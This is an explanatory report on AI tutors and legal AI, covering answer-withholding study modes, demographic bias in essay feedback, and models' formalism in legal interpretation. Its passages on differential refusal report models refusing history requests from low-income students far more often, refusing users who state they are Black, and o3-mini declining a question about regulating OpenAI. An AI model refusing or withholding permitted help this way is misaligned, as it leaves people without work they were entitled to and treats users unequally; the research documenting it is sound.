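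In history this matters even if the answer is accurate and fair, because weighing the sources is much of what pupils are there to learn. A national history contest for students has banned AI tools for brainstorming and for creating entries, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *In Social Studies, Does AI Shortcut Historical Thinking?*

The large developers now offer study modes, which are supposed to give hints and ask questions before giving answers. OpenAI explains in *Introducing study mode* that its version runs on hidden instructions, which are quick to revise but make the behaviour somewhat inconsistent, and that it plans to train the behaviour into its main models later. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that the study modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sometimes gave answers away in informal tests. Specialised tutors have the same problem. One tutor for cybersecurity students was instructed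 to guide them with questions, but it gave them a solution at the end of 14.5% of the conversations sampled in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026). It responded to similar questions sometimes with a hint and sometimes with the solution.

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) summarises the clearest evidence for withholding answers, a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school pupils. Pupils who had an ordinary chatbot did better in practice than pupils who had none, but worse in a later exam taken without it. Pupils who had a version of the same model that gave guidance instead of answers also did better in practice, and they did no worse in the exam.

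In Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of 52 causal studies, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a study of an online maths platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising text problems relative to graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. Overall, the review finds that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than to produce work, but neither use helps consistently.

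But an ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Those with access scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, and the gain was still there a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more looking for information.

Trials of guided tools often cannot show whether the guidance itself caused the gains. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary web searches and videos, with no clear gain in neuroscience. No group used plain ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether hints work better than answers. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li,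 Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own tools, and most of them required students to try a problem before seeing the answer. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. But the tools differed in many other ways, and the trial was too small to separate the effects of different designs.

AI tutors can also do harm. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some classes at a large US university access to an AI tutor. Compared with other sections of the same course, final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website fell by 0.90. They suspect that the tutor displaced other study.

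How students use a tool may matter as much as its design. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built an AI assistant for an econometrics course in Chile. Emails encouraging students to use it did not improve their midterm results. Before the final exam, a random half of the students received emails explaining how to use it as a tutor, with step-by-step reasoning and practice questions. They scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the other half. The gain appeared in questions that required written reasoning but not in multiple-choice questions.

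Better trials could settle much of this dispute by showing which method leaves students knowing more, but not how much that should count against what the student wants. A nurse taking an evening course might ask at midnight for the answer to one exercise because she understands the rest and has a shift at six. A tutor that insists on hints puts her learning ahead of her own decision, much like a doctor who overrides a patient for the patient's good. A school may make that decision for a thirteen-year-old, but it is much less clear that a software company should make it for the nurse.

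## How AI tutors treat students differently according to who they are

Most teachers want to treat their students equally, but they disagree about what that requires. Some think two students who hand in the same essay should get the same comments. Others think comments should fit the student, so that someone new to English gets a rule explained and a nervous writer gets some praise first. The risk of tailoring comments this way is that a teacher who expects less of a student may ask for less, and the student may then learn less.

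How an AI tutor responds to information about a student amounts to a position in this dispute. A teacher may type in this information, or a school's learning platform may supply it automatically from records of grades, language status and disability.

### The same essay from different students

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested how models' feedback on an essay changes when they are told something about the student. The researchers used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers told four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama) to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments to help the student revise. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student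 is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation". They used twelve such descriptions, so each model commented on each essay 13 times.

The researchers then looked for words more common in one set of comments than in another. Suppose "love" appears 60 times in 100,000 words of feedback to girls and 20 times in 100,000 words to boys. The ratio of the odds is about 3, and its logarithm, the log-odds ratio, is about 1.1. Counts of 6 and 2 would give the same ratio, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore divided each log-odds ratio by its standard error, which is roughly √(1/60 + 1/20) = 0.26 for the larger counts and √(1/6 + 1/2) = 0.82 for the smaller ones. The resulting z-scores are 4.3 and 1.3, and only a score beyond 1.96 counted as a difference. The full method also adds some counts from the combined feedback, which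 keeps rare words from producing extreme ratios.

For each description, the researchers kept the 20 most distinctive words that more than one model favoured. The table shows how much of the feedback these words made up, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topics.

| Description of the student | Some of the distinctive words | Share with no description | Share with the description |
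|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | formal, spelling, verb, mistake | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | help, easier, shorter, let's | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Low-achieving | should, spelling, avoid, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting, love | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Black | great, powerful, systemic, our | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, polished | 1.7% | 3.7% |
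| Asian | culture, respect, academic, education | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful, feel | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Black students got more praise, such as "Your personal story is powerful!", and fewer comments with words like "evidence", "claim" and "unclear". White students more often got advice to add specific evidence. GPT-3.5 wrote to a girl that community service could benefit "girls like us", and GPT-4o's feedback to an Asian student recommended capitalising "I" to show self-respect. Low-achieving students got curt spelling corrections, while high achievers got suggestions to answer counterarguments. Students described as motivated got more direct criticism than those described as unmotivated.

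Some increase in the table was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose words that were more common in the same comments they then measured, but the sizes of the increases are still informative. The race and gender results also depended on the assignment. Only 24% to 38% of the top words for race and gender were the same for both essay topics, compared with 63% to 72% for achievement, learning needs and motivation, although many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. No student revised an essay in response to the comments, so the study cannot show whether anybody learned less.

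People have read the findings in opposite ways. Del Guidice (2026) reported for Fox News that AI gave more praise to Black students' essays. The Hechinger Report quoted Tanya Baker, head of the nonprofit National Writing Project, who worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. Both accounts fit the data, because praise increased while words about argument and evidence became rarer. Tan called the comments written without any description of the student rather discouraging and focused on corrections, so they are not a neutral standard either, and some extra praise might have improved them.

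Tailoring feedback to a description of the student is easier to defend for some descriptions than for others. An English learner who misses a capital letter may never have learned the rule, while another student may simply have slipped, so it can make sense to explain the rule to the English learner. But the models also used words such as "argument", "evidence" and "counterargument" less often with English learners, and learning English doesn't reduce a student's need for help with those. A student's race is no reason to change the advice on an argument the student has already written.

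Tan and colleagues think that fitting the teaching to the student may be better than ignoring who the student is, provided that the developer states openly how the tool does it. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who takes a narrower approach. She gives her AI writing coach a scoring rubric and a goal, such as getting a student who writes one to three sentences to write four or five, but leaves out the student's background. The feedback then fits what the student can do now, without a label from which the model might infer other things about the student.

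### Names and newer models

Teachers rarely tell a tool a student's race, but they may well enter a name. When Tan and colleagues replaced the explicit descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same shifts appeared. For example, feedback to students with Black names used more of the words that had distinguished feedback to students described as Black. But the effects were smaller and less consistent than with the descriptions, and often hard to distinguish from noise.

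All four models were already old when the study came out in 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it on current ones. The closest study is *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested five tutors, including GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The tutors taught maths, physics and chemistry to a simulated student, played by the same language model each time. Only what the tutor was told about the student changed, such as whether the student's first language was English. Another model judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, held back the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested a usable next step and corrected errors in a suitable tone.

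The researchers compared the scores for each question under two descriptions and summarised the differences as a number between −1 and 1. Zero favours neither group, and the researchers treated anything beyond 0.10 in either direction as meaningful. The largest gaps were in physics and related to language and immigration. For first language, the average gap size was 0.206 for GPT-5-mini and 0.281 for a DeepSeek model. Gaps by gender and family income were generally smaller.

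These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they show that the teaching differed but not which group was taught better. For the same reason, chance differences never cancel out. Across the 150 physics questions that GPT-5-mini answered, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.08, or more if many of the pairs were tied. The gap of 0.206 is probably real, but some of the gaps just above 0.10 may not be.

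Extra training in how to teach did not remove the gaps. A version of the Chinese model Qwen with this training had a smaller gap in tone in physics than the original Qwen (0.163 compared with 0.294). But its first-language gap in maths was 0.144, about twice the original's.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

Korver and colleagues, whose study compared chatbots with state history standards, also varied the race and gender of the student asking for homework help. The chatbots adapted their answers to the student's grade level but showed minimal sensitivity to race or gender. This seems to contradict the essay study, but Korver and colleagues measured only the length of an answer, its sentiment (how positive or negative it sounds) and its reading level. For reading level they used the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

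grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Two comments from the essay study show what these measures can miss. GPT-4o told a student described as male, "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim." Llama told a student described as Hispanic, "Remember to use standard English spelling and grammar to convey your argument effectively." Each comment has 13 words and 25 syllables, so the formula gives both the same grade level:

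0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × 25/13 − 15.59 = 12.2

Neither comment contains praise or blame, so their sentiment scores would probably be close too. An audit using only these three measures would find almost no difference between the comments, although one is about strengthening the argument and the other is about improving the spelling.

Counting words carries the opposite risk, because with thousands of comments a log-odds test can detect shifts that no student would notice. For instance, the distinctive words for girls rose only from 6.1% to 6.7% of the feedback, although some individual comments were plainly stereotyped.

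EduFair-Bench measured both teaching quality and surface features, such as the number of words per turn, in the same conversations. When the tutors received only a name, the measures of teaching quality changed more than the surface measures. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 17,000 explanations from nine models and found the most bias by income and disability and the least by gender and race. Zhao and colleagues class it among the studies that look at features such as length and reading level rather than teaching strategy, and this focus may help to explain its results.

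The tasks also differed. Korver and colleagues used mostly newer models and asked them to explain historical events, not to assess students' work. A model could explain the Vietnam War in much the same way to everyone and still give some students less demanding feedback on their essays.

### Differential refusal in a history lesson

*The Paternalistic Filter*, by Popovici, Ionascu and Dumitran, looked for differential refusal, where a model refuses the same request more often for some groups than for others. Refusals are easier to count than changes of emphasis, and they leave the student without an answer. The study collected 1,800 responses from four models asked to teach the Romanian Revolution of 1989. The record of its anonymized dataset (2026) lists the models as GPT-OSS, LLaMA, DeepSeek and Kimi K2. Hidden instructions described one of five students: a baseline student, a Roma student,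 a Hungarian student, a student from a top socio-economic tier, and a student from a low one. Each request asked for a general explanation, an account of causes and consequences, or a score from 1 to 10 for how well justified a claim is.

Popovici and colleagues report in their abstract that "safety-aligned models" blocked 76.7% of requests from low-tier students, but they do not name the models or give the number of requests there. If the 1,800 responses were spread evenly across the four models, five types of student and three kinds of request, each combination had 30 responses. The figure could then mean 23 refusals out of 30 by one model to one kind of request, 69 out of 90 by one model across all three kinds, or 276 out of 360 by all four models together. The term "safety-aligned" suggests that the figure does not cover all four.

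The abstract also leaves out how often the models refused the other students. If they blocked 70% of the top-tier student's requests too, the main problem would be that they avoid the subject, whereas a rate of 5% would mean the study had found severe discrimination. And if the description of the low-tier student combined poverty with poor grades, for example, nobody could tell which of the two had triggered the refusals. The figure is a good reason to test history tutors for differential refusal, but it shouldn't be quoted as the rate at which AI tutors turn poor students away.

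The audit also found that when students did receive answers, marginalised students got about a third as much political complexity, such as the disputed theory that the revolution was really a coup. The ratio of victimhood words to political words was five times as high in LLaMA's answers to Roma students as in its answers to elite students. A teacher might reasonably postpone the coup theory for a student who doesn't yet know the basic events, but being Roma is not evidence that a student doesn't know them.

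Studies outside tutoring make it more plausible that models refuse some users more often. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 gave less accurate answers to users who said they had little education, weak English or a home outside the United States, and withheld information from them more often. MIT News points out that features such as ChatGPT's Memory, which keeps information about a user between conversations, could make such unequal treatment more common.

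Haq and Saldías compared stating an identity with signalling it through dialect. They collected more than 24,000 one-sentence answers on gender, race, religion and politics from two fairly small open models. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. When the request instead imitated African American English, they almost never refused, though their answers were more negative in tone. The imitation began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so its casual manner may have had as much effect as the dialect. Even so, an audit that states a student's identity, as the Romanian one did, may be a poor guide to how a model treats students who never mention theirs.

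### Standard English

Even if an AI tutor corrected every student in the same way, someone would still have to decide what counts as an error. Schools usually expect standard academic English, which is closer to some children's home speech than to others'. African American English has consistent rules of its own. "She be working", for example, means she works regularly, so a tutor that changes it to "she is working" changes the meaning as well as the grammar.

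Most language models default to Standard English because of how they were trained. Haq and Saldías summarise research showing that automated quality filters disproportionately remove African American English from training text, and that it makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some major collections. Reward models, which score answers during training, also tend to score African American English lower.

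Those who want AI tutors to insist on standard English argue that exam boards, universities and employers will judge students by it. They say a tutor that accepts other forms may spare a student's feelings but keep her from getting a job later, and that students who don't hear standard English at home will lose most. Opponents reply that constant correction teaches children that their families speak badly and takes attention away from their ideas. They add that prejudiced employers are the ones who should change, and that schools help to sustain the prejudice.

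Many teachers take a middle course and teach standard English as the form that certain occasions require, without calling other forms wrong. A letter to a principal is such an occasion, so a tutor could reasonably point out where the letter departs from the standard. Lowering the mark for the student's reasoning because of her dialect is harder to justify. Critics of the middle course object that it still ranks the forms, since students must always switch to standard English and never away from it.

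The pattern in *Marked Pedagogies* fits none of these views. For the same essays, words such as "English", "formal" and "vocabulary" were more common in comments to Hispanic students than in comments to White students, while "grammar", "spelling" and "correct" were less common in comments to Black students. People who think every student must master standard English should object that Black students got less help with it, and those who think tutors should correct students' English less should object that Hispanic students got more correction than White students.

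## How language models interpret the law and weigh rules against fairness

American judges often decide what a law or contract means by asking how an ordinary person would understand its words, and a few have asked a chatbot. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether ordinary usage should determine the meaning. They also disagree about whether to follow a clear rule when the result would be unfair, and whether it is acceptable to break a contract and compensate the other party.

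### Three old disputes

A robber in the United States can get a longer sentence if he "physically restrained" his victims. If he only pointed a gun at them, a judge who puts the text first asks whether people would ordinarily call that physical restraint, and many would say that it takes a rope or a locked door. A judge who puts purpose first asks what the rule is for, and if it exists to punish robbers who stop people from getting away, pointing a gun would count.

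Those who favour following a law's text argue that legislators voted for the words, that citizens can only obey what they can read, and that judges who look for a law's purpose may read their own aims into it. Their opponents reply that drafters cannot foresee every case and that a literal reading sometimes defeats the law's purpose. A survey could show how people use the phrase, but it could not settle whether that usage should determine the length of a prison sentence.

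Even when a rule's meaning is clear, judges can disagree about whether to follow it. Suppose a shopkeeper may renew her lease if she gives notice by 1 March, but she gives it on 2 March because she was in hospital. The landlord has lost nothing by the delay. A formalist judge, who applies the stated rule regardless of sympathy or the fairness of the result, will let the lease end. Another judge might excuse the delay. Formalists say that people can plan around a firm rule, and that keeping a shop should not depend on a judge's sympathy. Their critics say that rules are rough guides to good results, and that a judge should not have to follow a rule when she can see it would produce a bad one.

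Richard Posner and Seana Shiffrin disagree about whether a business that promises something in a contract must do it or may pay damages instead.

### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

In 2024 a US federal appeals court heard a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the word and wrote about their answers in a separate opinion. He found them helpful, though the word's meaning did not determine the outcome, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Later that year he asked chatbots about the phrase "physically restrained" in a robbery case.

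Newsom argued that language models should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word because their training text runs "from the highest-minded to the lowest", from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads (quoted in *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025). In the second case he was more cautious and described models as an aid to be used alongside dictionaries.

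The proposal is attractive because the alternatives are poor. A dictionary defines a word without the context of the dispute. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in a hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English would probably be the most useful method, but courts rarely have the time or money for that, whereas a chatbot answers in seconds.

Other judges are divided. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes *Ross v. United States*, a Washington, DC, case in which the main opinion rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge. A concurring judge was hopeful about AI in courts if the courts could solve security and privacy problems, and a dissenting judge used ChatGPT's answers to support his position.

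A judge who asks a model only for the ordinary meaning of a legal text has already given its wording priority over its purpose. Even an accurate answer cannot show that this was the right choice.

### How the wording of the question changes the answer

A model that replaces a poll should give the same answer when someone rephrases the question, and its answers should match what people say. Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on both points, using 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies. About 30 people had already judged each dispute. In one, a policy covers a car's accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's satellite navigation system.

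The researchers put every dispute to every model in nine formats, keeping the facts and the policy the same. One format asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". Some asked whether the model agreed that the policyholder was covered, or was not covered, and others asked whether it disagreed. Two offered lettered options.

Fifteen models judged 138 insurance disputes, with each question asked in nine formats. A model gave the same verdict in all nine formats in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. One large Llama model's share of "covered" verdicts changed by 46 percentage points when the researchers asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered, rather than covered. Three models each gave one verdict for all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they almost certainly weren't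 responding to the facts. The researchers warn that a lawyer could try different wordings until one produced the answer she wanted.

The figure of nine out of 2,070 overstates the inconsistency, because a single stray answer counts as a failure and some of the formats, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, could confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome formats, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

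GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered, and they predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of the disputes. The 83% is a best case, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Answering "covered" every time would have matched the majority in 61% of the disputes.

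One of GPT-4's misses involved a policy that covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". A sculptor had filled her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. The question drew attention to the words "internal source", which fit a bathtub well enough, but the tub leaked paint rather than water.

Purushothama and colleagues discuss a study by Eric Martínez, who found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases. He concluded that models can track the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Comparing the model with courts, as Martínez does, is fairer if a judge would otherwise rely on her own intuition, although a litigant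 can at least challenge her reasons on appeal.

Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument is about what models learn from text. A follow-up study by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5, when using extended reasoning, answered fairly consistently across wordings, but its answers still did not match people's well. Newer models may therefore be much more consistent but still not be good substitutes for a poll.

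### Whether a model can speak for ordinary people

*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, distinguishes between a method that is unreliable and one that measures the wrong thing. It compares an unreliable method to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. Its example of measuring the wrong thing is a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. Such a survey could be huge and perfectly repeatable and still provide no evidence about the sun. The paper also objects that society accepts a judge's opinion because the judge has worked from the legal sources to a conclusion, while a model can produce text that reads like the result of that work without anyone having done it.

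Curl and colleagues explain that a chatbot may not talk like an ordinary person because the examples developers use to make it helpful and polite come from a small and unusual group of people, and increasingly from other models. Some users have noticed that ChatGPT uses "delve" far more often than Americans do. Curl and colleagues trace this to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is common in formal English.

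Curl and colleagues also worry about who controls the tool. A judge picks her own clerks, the assistants who research and draft for her, but an AI company can change its model at any time without telling her. When they asked OpenAI's o3-mini for laws that could serve as a model for regulating companies like OpenAI, it refused. When they asked the same about Anthropic, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. The test was informal, but a judge in a case involving OpenAI would want to know about it.

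Better models could meet some of these objections, but Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, raise others that would still apply. They argue that finding the ordinary meaning requires discretionary decisions, such as whose usage counts and how large a majority is enough. They also argue that applying a legal term is always partly a value judgment, and that crowdsourcing the meaning of law has no democratic legitimacy.

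If Pruss and Allen are right about legitimacy, their argument also counts against Roberts's poll of 100 people. A textualist could answer that legislators write for the public, so a judge who asks what the public understands is carrying out the legislators' decision. That answer is good when 83% of people agree, as they did about the paint, but much weaker when they split 55 to 45. Such a split may just mean that the word is ambiguous. Courts often resolve ambiguities in an insurance policy in favour of the policyholder, which is itself a judgment about fairness between insurers and their customers.

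### Predicting a term that the contract left out

Grimmelmann and colleagues also say that no experiment can show whether a model's interpretation is correct, because there is no answer key for legal meaning. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman tried to create an answer key from real contracts. They hid a negotiated term in each contract and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Hoffman explains in *Contract MadLibs* that the contracts included a talent agency's deal with a touring rapper and a bottle maker's agreement with a tea company. Each reader also got a realistic story in which the hidden term would matter.

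Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. Models from different developers, given different prompts, consistently gave the same answer. They also did well on 119 more contracts. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote parts of a contract, the predictions changed accordingly, so the models were not just reproducing what such contracts usually contain.

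Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat the model's prediction as ordinary evidence, which the other side can contest and the judge can reject. Businesses could also name the model in advance in a "Choice of Model" clause. The proposal is more modest than letting a chatbot define a word, and it partly answers the objection about legitimacy, because a judge with public authority still decides the case.

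The experiment is strong evidence that the rest of a contract reveals a lot about its missing terms, but the parties had agreed on every term that Arbel and Hoffman hid. In a real dispute, the parties may have left a point open because they could not agree on it, and then there is no agreed term to recover. Arbel and Hoffman accept this limit for deliberate disagreements. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially standard but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual, which was still better than any group of people tested. A company that had bargained for something unusual would therefore have good reason to contest a model's answer as evidence.

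A term may be unfair even if a model correctly predicts that the parties would have agreed to it. In the rewritten contracts, the predictions changed with the bargaining power that the new wording implied. A young musician signing with a powerful agency would probably have accepted a bad term on cancelled concerts, and an accurate model will predict that term. Some lawyers think a court should fill a gap in a contract with the term the parties would have agreed to, while others think it should choose a fair one.

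### Sympathy and precedent in a war crimes appeal

Researchers can test whether a model is a formalist by changing legally irrelevant details and seeing whether its decision changes. Posner and Saran (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had carried out on 31 US federal judges. The participants decided an appeal in a war crimes case adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

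The case came in four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. GPT-4o responded only to the precedent, as a strict formalist would and as law students had in the same experiment. The judges responded instead to whether the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

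The experiment split 31 judges across four versions, about eight per version, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. It is better evidence that sympathy influenced the judges than that precedent did not.

### Which state's law applies to a car accident

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger injured in a car accident while a friend was giving him a lift. According to a description on Hacker News, participants played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota deciding whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. One version of the case called for a fixed rule and the other for a flexible standard, which leaves more to the judge. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal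 Industry?*

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every run, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

On one reading, the judges made mistakes. Whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs an accident should not depend on who is more likeable, and two people with the same claim should get the same answer. In a lecture on the experiments, Eric Posner said that some judges got facts or law wrong. A Hacker News commenter says that federal judges leave technical questions like this to their clerks, so many may have been out of practice. That would explain the errors but would also make the test a poor measure of how courts perform.

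On the other reading, the judges were right to depart from the rule. Posner and Saran had argued in their first paper that this apparent weakness in human judges is really a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this with approval. She also enjoys their point that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who prefers it to the judges should also prefer students to judges. Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* defines an "error" as any departure from the law, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may be using the discretion it gives her.

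We cannot tell from the 52% figure which reading is right. If the law favours the more sympathetic party in half of the versions, a judge who always sided with that party would follow the law 50% of the time, and so would a judge who tossed a coin. If the judges departed from the law out of wisdom, they should do so mostly where it gives the harsher result, and less often under the fixed rule, which gives a judge little discretion. The judges followed the fixed rule somewhat more often than the standard, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

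Eric Posner suggests that models learn formalism from the "official story" of the law. In published opinions, judges give rules and precedents as the reasons for their decisions and seldom mention sympathy for the people involved. If he is right, models could have acquired this norm without any developer choosing it.

### Law or justice, but not a balance

Katz and Zamir (2026) found in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* that the formalism of the language models they tested depended on the instructions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short invented cases and produced about 50,000 decisions.

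The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in their reasons, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. People balanced law and justice. In the lease example, a model that behaved this way would end the shopkeeper's lease if told to follow the law and renew it if told to decide according to justice. A human judge told to follow the law would still give some weight to the hospital stay.

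Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, made them somewhat less formalist, but they were still far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran similarly failed to make GPT-4o decide like a judge. A prompt can apparently push a model from one side to the other more easily than it can produce a compromise.

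Whoever writes a language model's instructions has a lot of influence over the outcome. A company that sells software to courts might write "apply the law" into its hidden instructions because that sounds neutral, but in a system where judges are expected to soften harsh rules, the company would be taking the formalist side. Telling the model to be fair would be no better, because the software would then ignore rules that people had relied on.

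The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually a virtue, but Katz and Zamir also discuss its drawbacks. If ten shopkeepers with late notices go before ten judges, some will probably keep their shops. That is unfair to the rest, but the conflicting decisions give a higher court a reason to reconsider the rule. If one model decides all ten cases, all ten shopkeepers may lose, and no one could tell from the results that the question was close.

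### Whether to break a contract

An AI legal assistant advising a client has to weigh the client's interests against the other party's, and the dispute over breaking contracts is a good test of how it weighs them. The economic argument for breach is easiest to see with numbers.

Suppose a carpenter has agreed to build Ana a cabinet for $5,000, payable on delivery. The work will cost him $4,000, and the cabinet is worth $6,000 to her. Ben then offers him $7,500 for a cabinet, but the carpenter has time to build only one. If he breaks his contract with Ana, he owes her expectation damages, the sum that leaves her as well off as if he had kept it. That is $6,000 − $5,000 = $1,000.

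| | Carpenter gains | Ana gains |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the contract | 5,000 − 4,000 = $1,000 | 6,000 − 5,000 = $1,000 |
| He breaks it and pays damages | 7,500 − 4,000 − 1,000 = $2,500 | $1,000 |

Economists call this an efficient breach because the carpenter is $1,500 better off and Ana is no worse off. He gains from breaking the contract only if Ben offers more than $6,000, which is what the cabinet is worth to Ana. Full damages therefore lead the carpenter to work for whoever values his time most.

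The result depends on Ana getting the full $1,000. If she can prove a loss of only $300, the carpenter will gain from breaking the contract at any offer above $5,300. He might then sell the cabinet to Ben for $5,500, although Ana values it more. Legal fees and delay make her position worse. Shiffrin's objection would stand even if the damages fully covered Ana's loss, because the carpenter made a decision that belonged to her. He could have asked her to release him and offered her part of the $1,500.

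The models in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* made 158,388 decisions about cases of this kind. In the baseline, GPT-5 advised breach 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. A client's advice would therefore have depended largely on which model the law firm used.

The rates are precise because there were many decisions, but all the decisions concern variations on one kind of case. Rizner suggests that the models may have different "normative guardrails", since they agreed on the arithmetic. Claude may instead have given more weight to practical risks that the arithmetic left out, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by stating in the case that nobody will sue or find out, then checking whether the advice changes.

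Some of the contracts had a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for breach. Models advised breach more often when the contract had this clause, by 8.9 percentage points on average and by 18.1 points for Claude Opus 4.1. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had found the same tendency in people. The tendency is reasonable, because parties who set a price on breach have arguably agreed that either of them may breach and pay it, in which case Shiffrin's complaint has less force.

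The effect of telling a model to act as the client's attorney is harder to defend. The instruction raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0, and left GPT-5's at 100%. If the effect came from lawyers owing more to their clients than a neutral adviser does, the instruction should have moved all the models in the same direction. A firm that adds it to make the advice more professional cannot tell which direction the advice will shift without testing its own model.

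Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, recommends that lawyers disclose their models and prompts and check important advice with several systems. Businesses that expect to rely on AI could also agree on a "model of record" when they sign a contract. Checking several systems would at least show a client that the question is open. But it would not settle whether she should break the contract, and taking the majority answer would hide the disagreement again.

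### Whether legal doctrine can restrain a model

Human judges have to justify their decisions with doctrine, the established tests and precedents for applying a law. Formalists think doctrine largely determines the result. Legal realists, who emerged in the early twentieth century, suspected that judges often reach a conclusion and then find doctrine to support it. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) ask whether a duty to reason from doctrine could stop an AI clerk from introducing ideological bias into a judge's work.

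Seven models (two of them GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning) read summaries of the facts from 13 European Court of Human Rights rulings on freedom of assembly. For each case, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and gave reasons. Given only the facts, they matched the court 73% of the time.

The researchers then added legal doctrine in several ways. The simplest version explained the court's four steps: whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified, and what follows. Other versions also searched the court's guide to its case law and gave the model relevant passages, a structured map of legal questions and precedents, or both. In the most elaborate version, GPT-5 first turned this material into an outline of the questions to answer.

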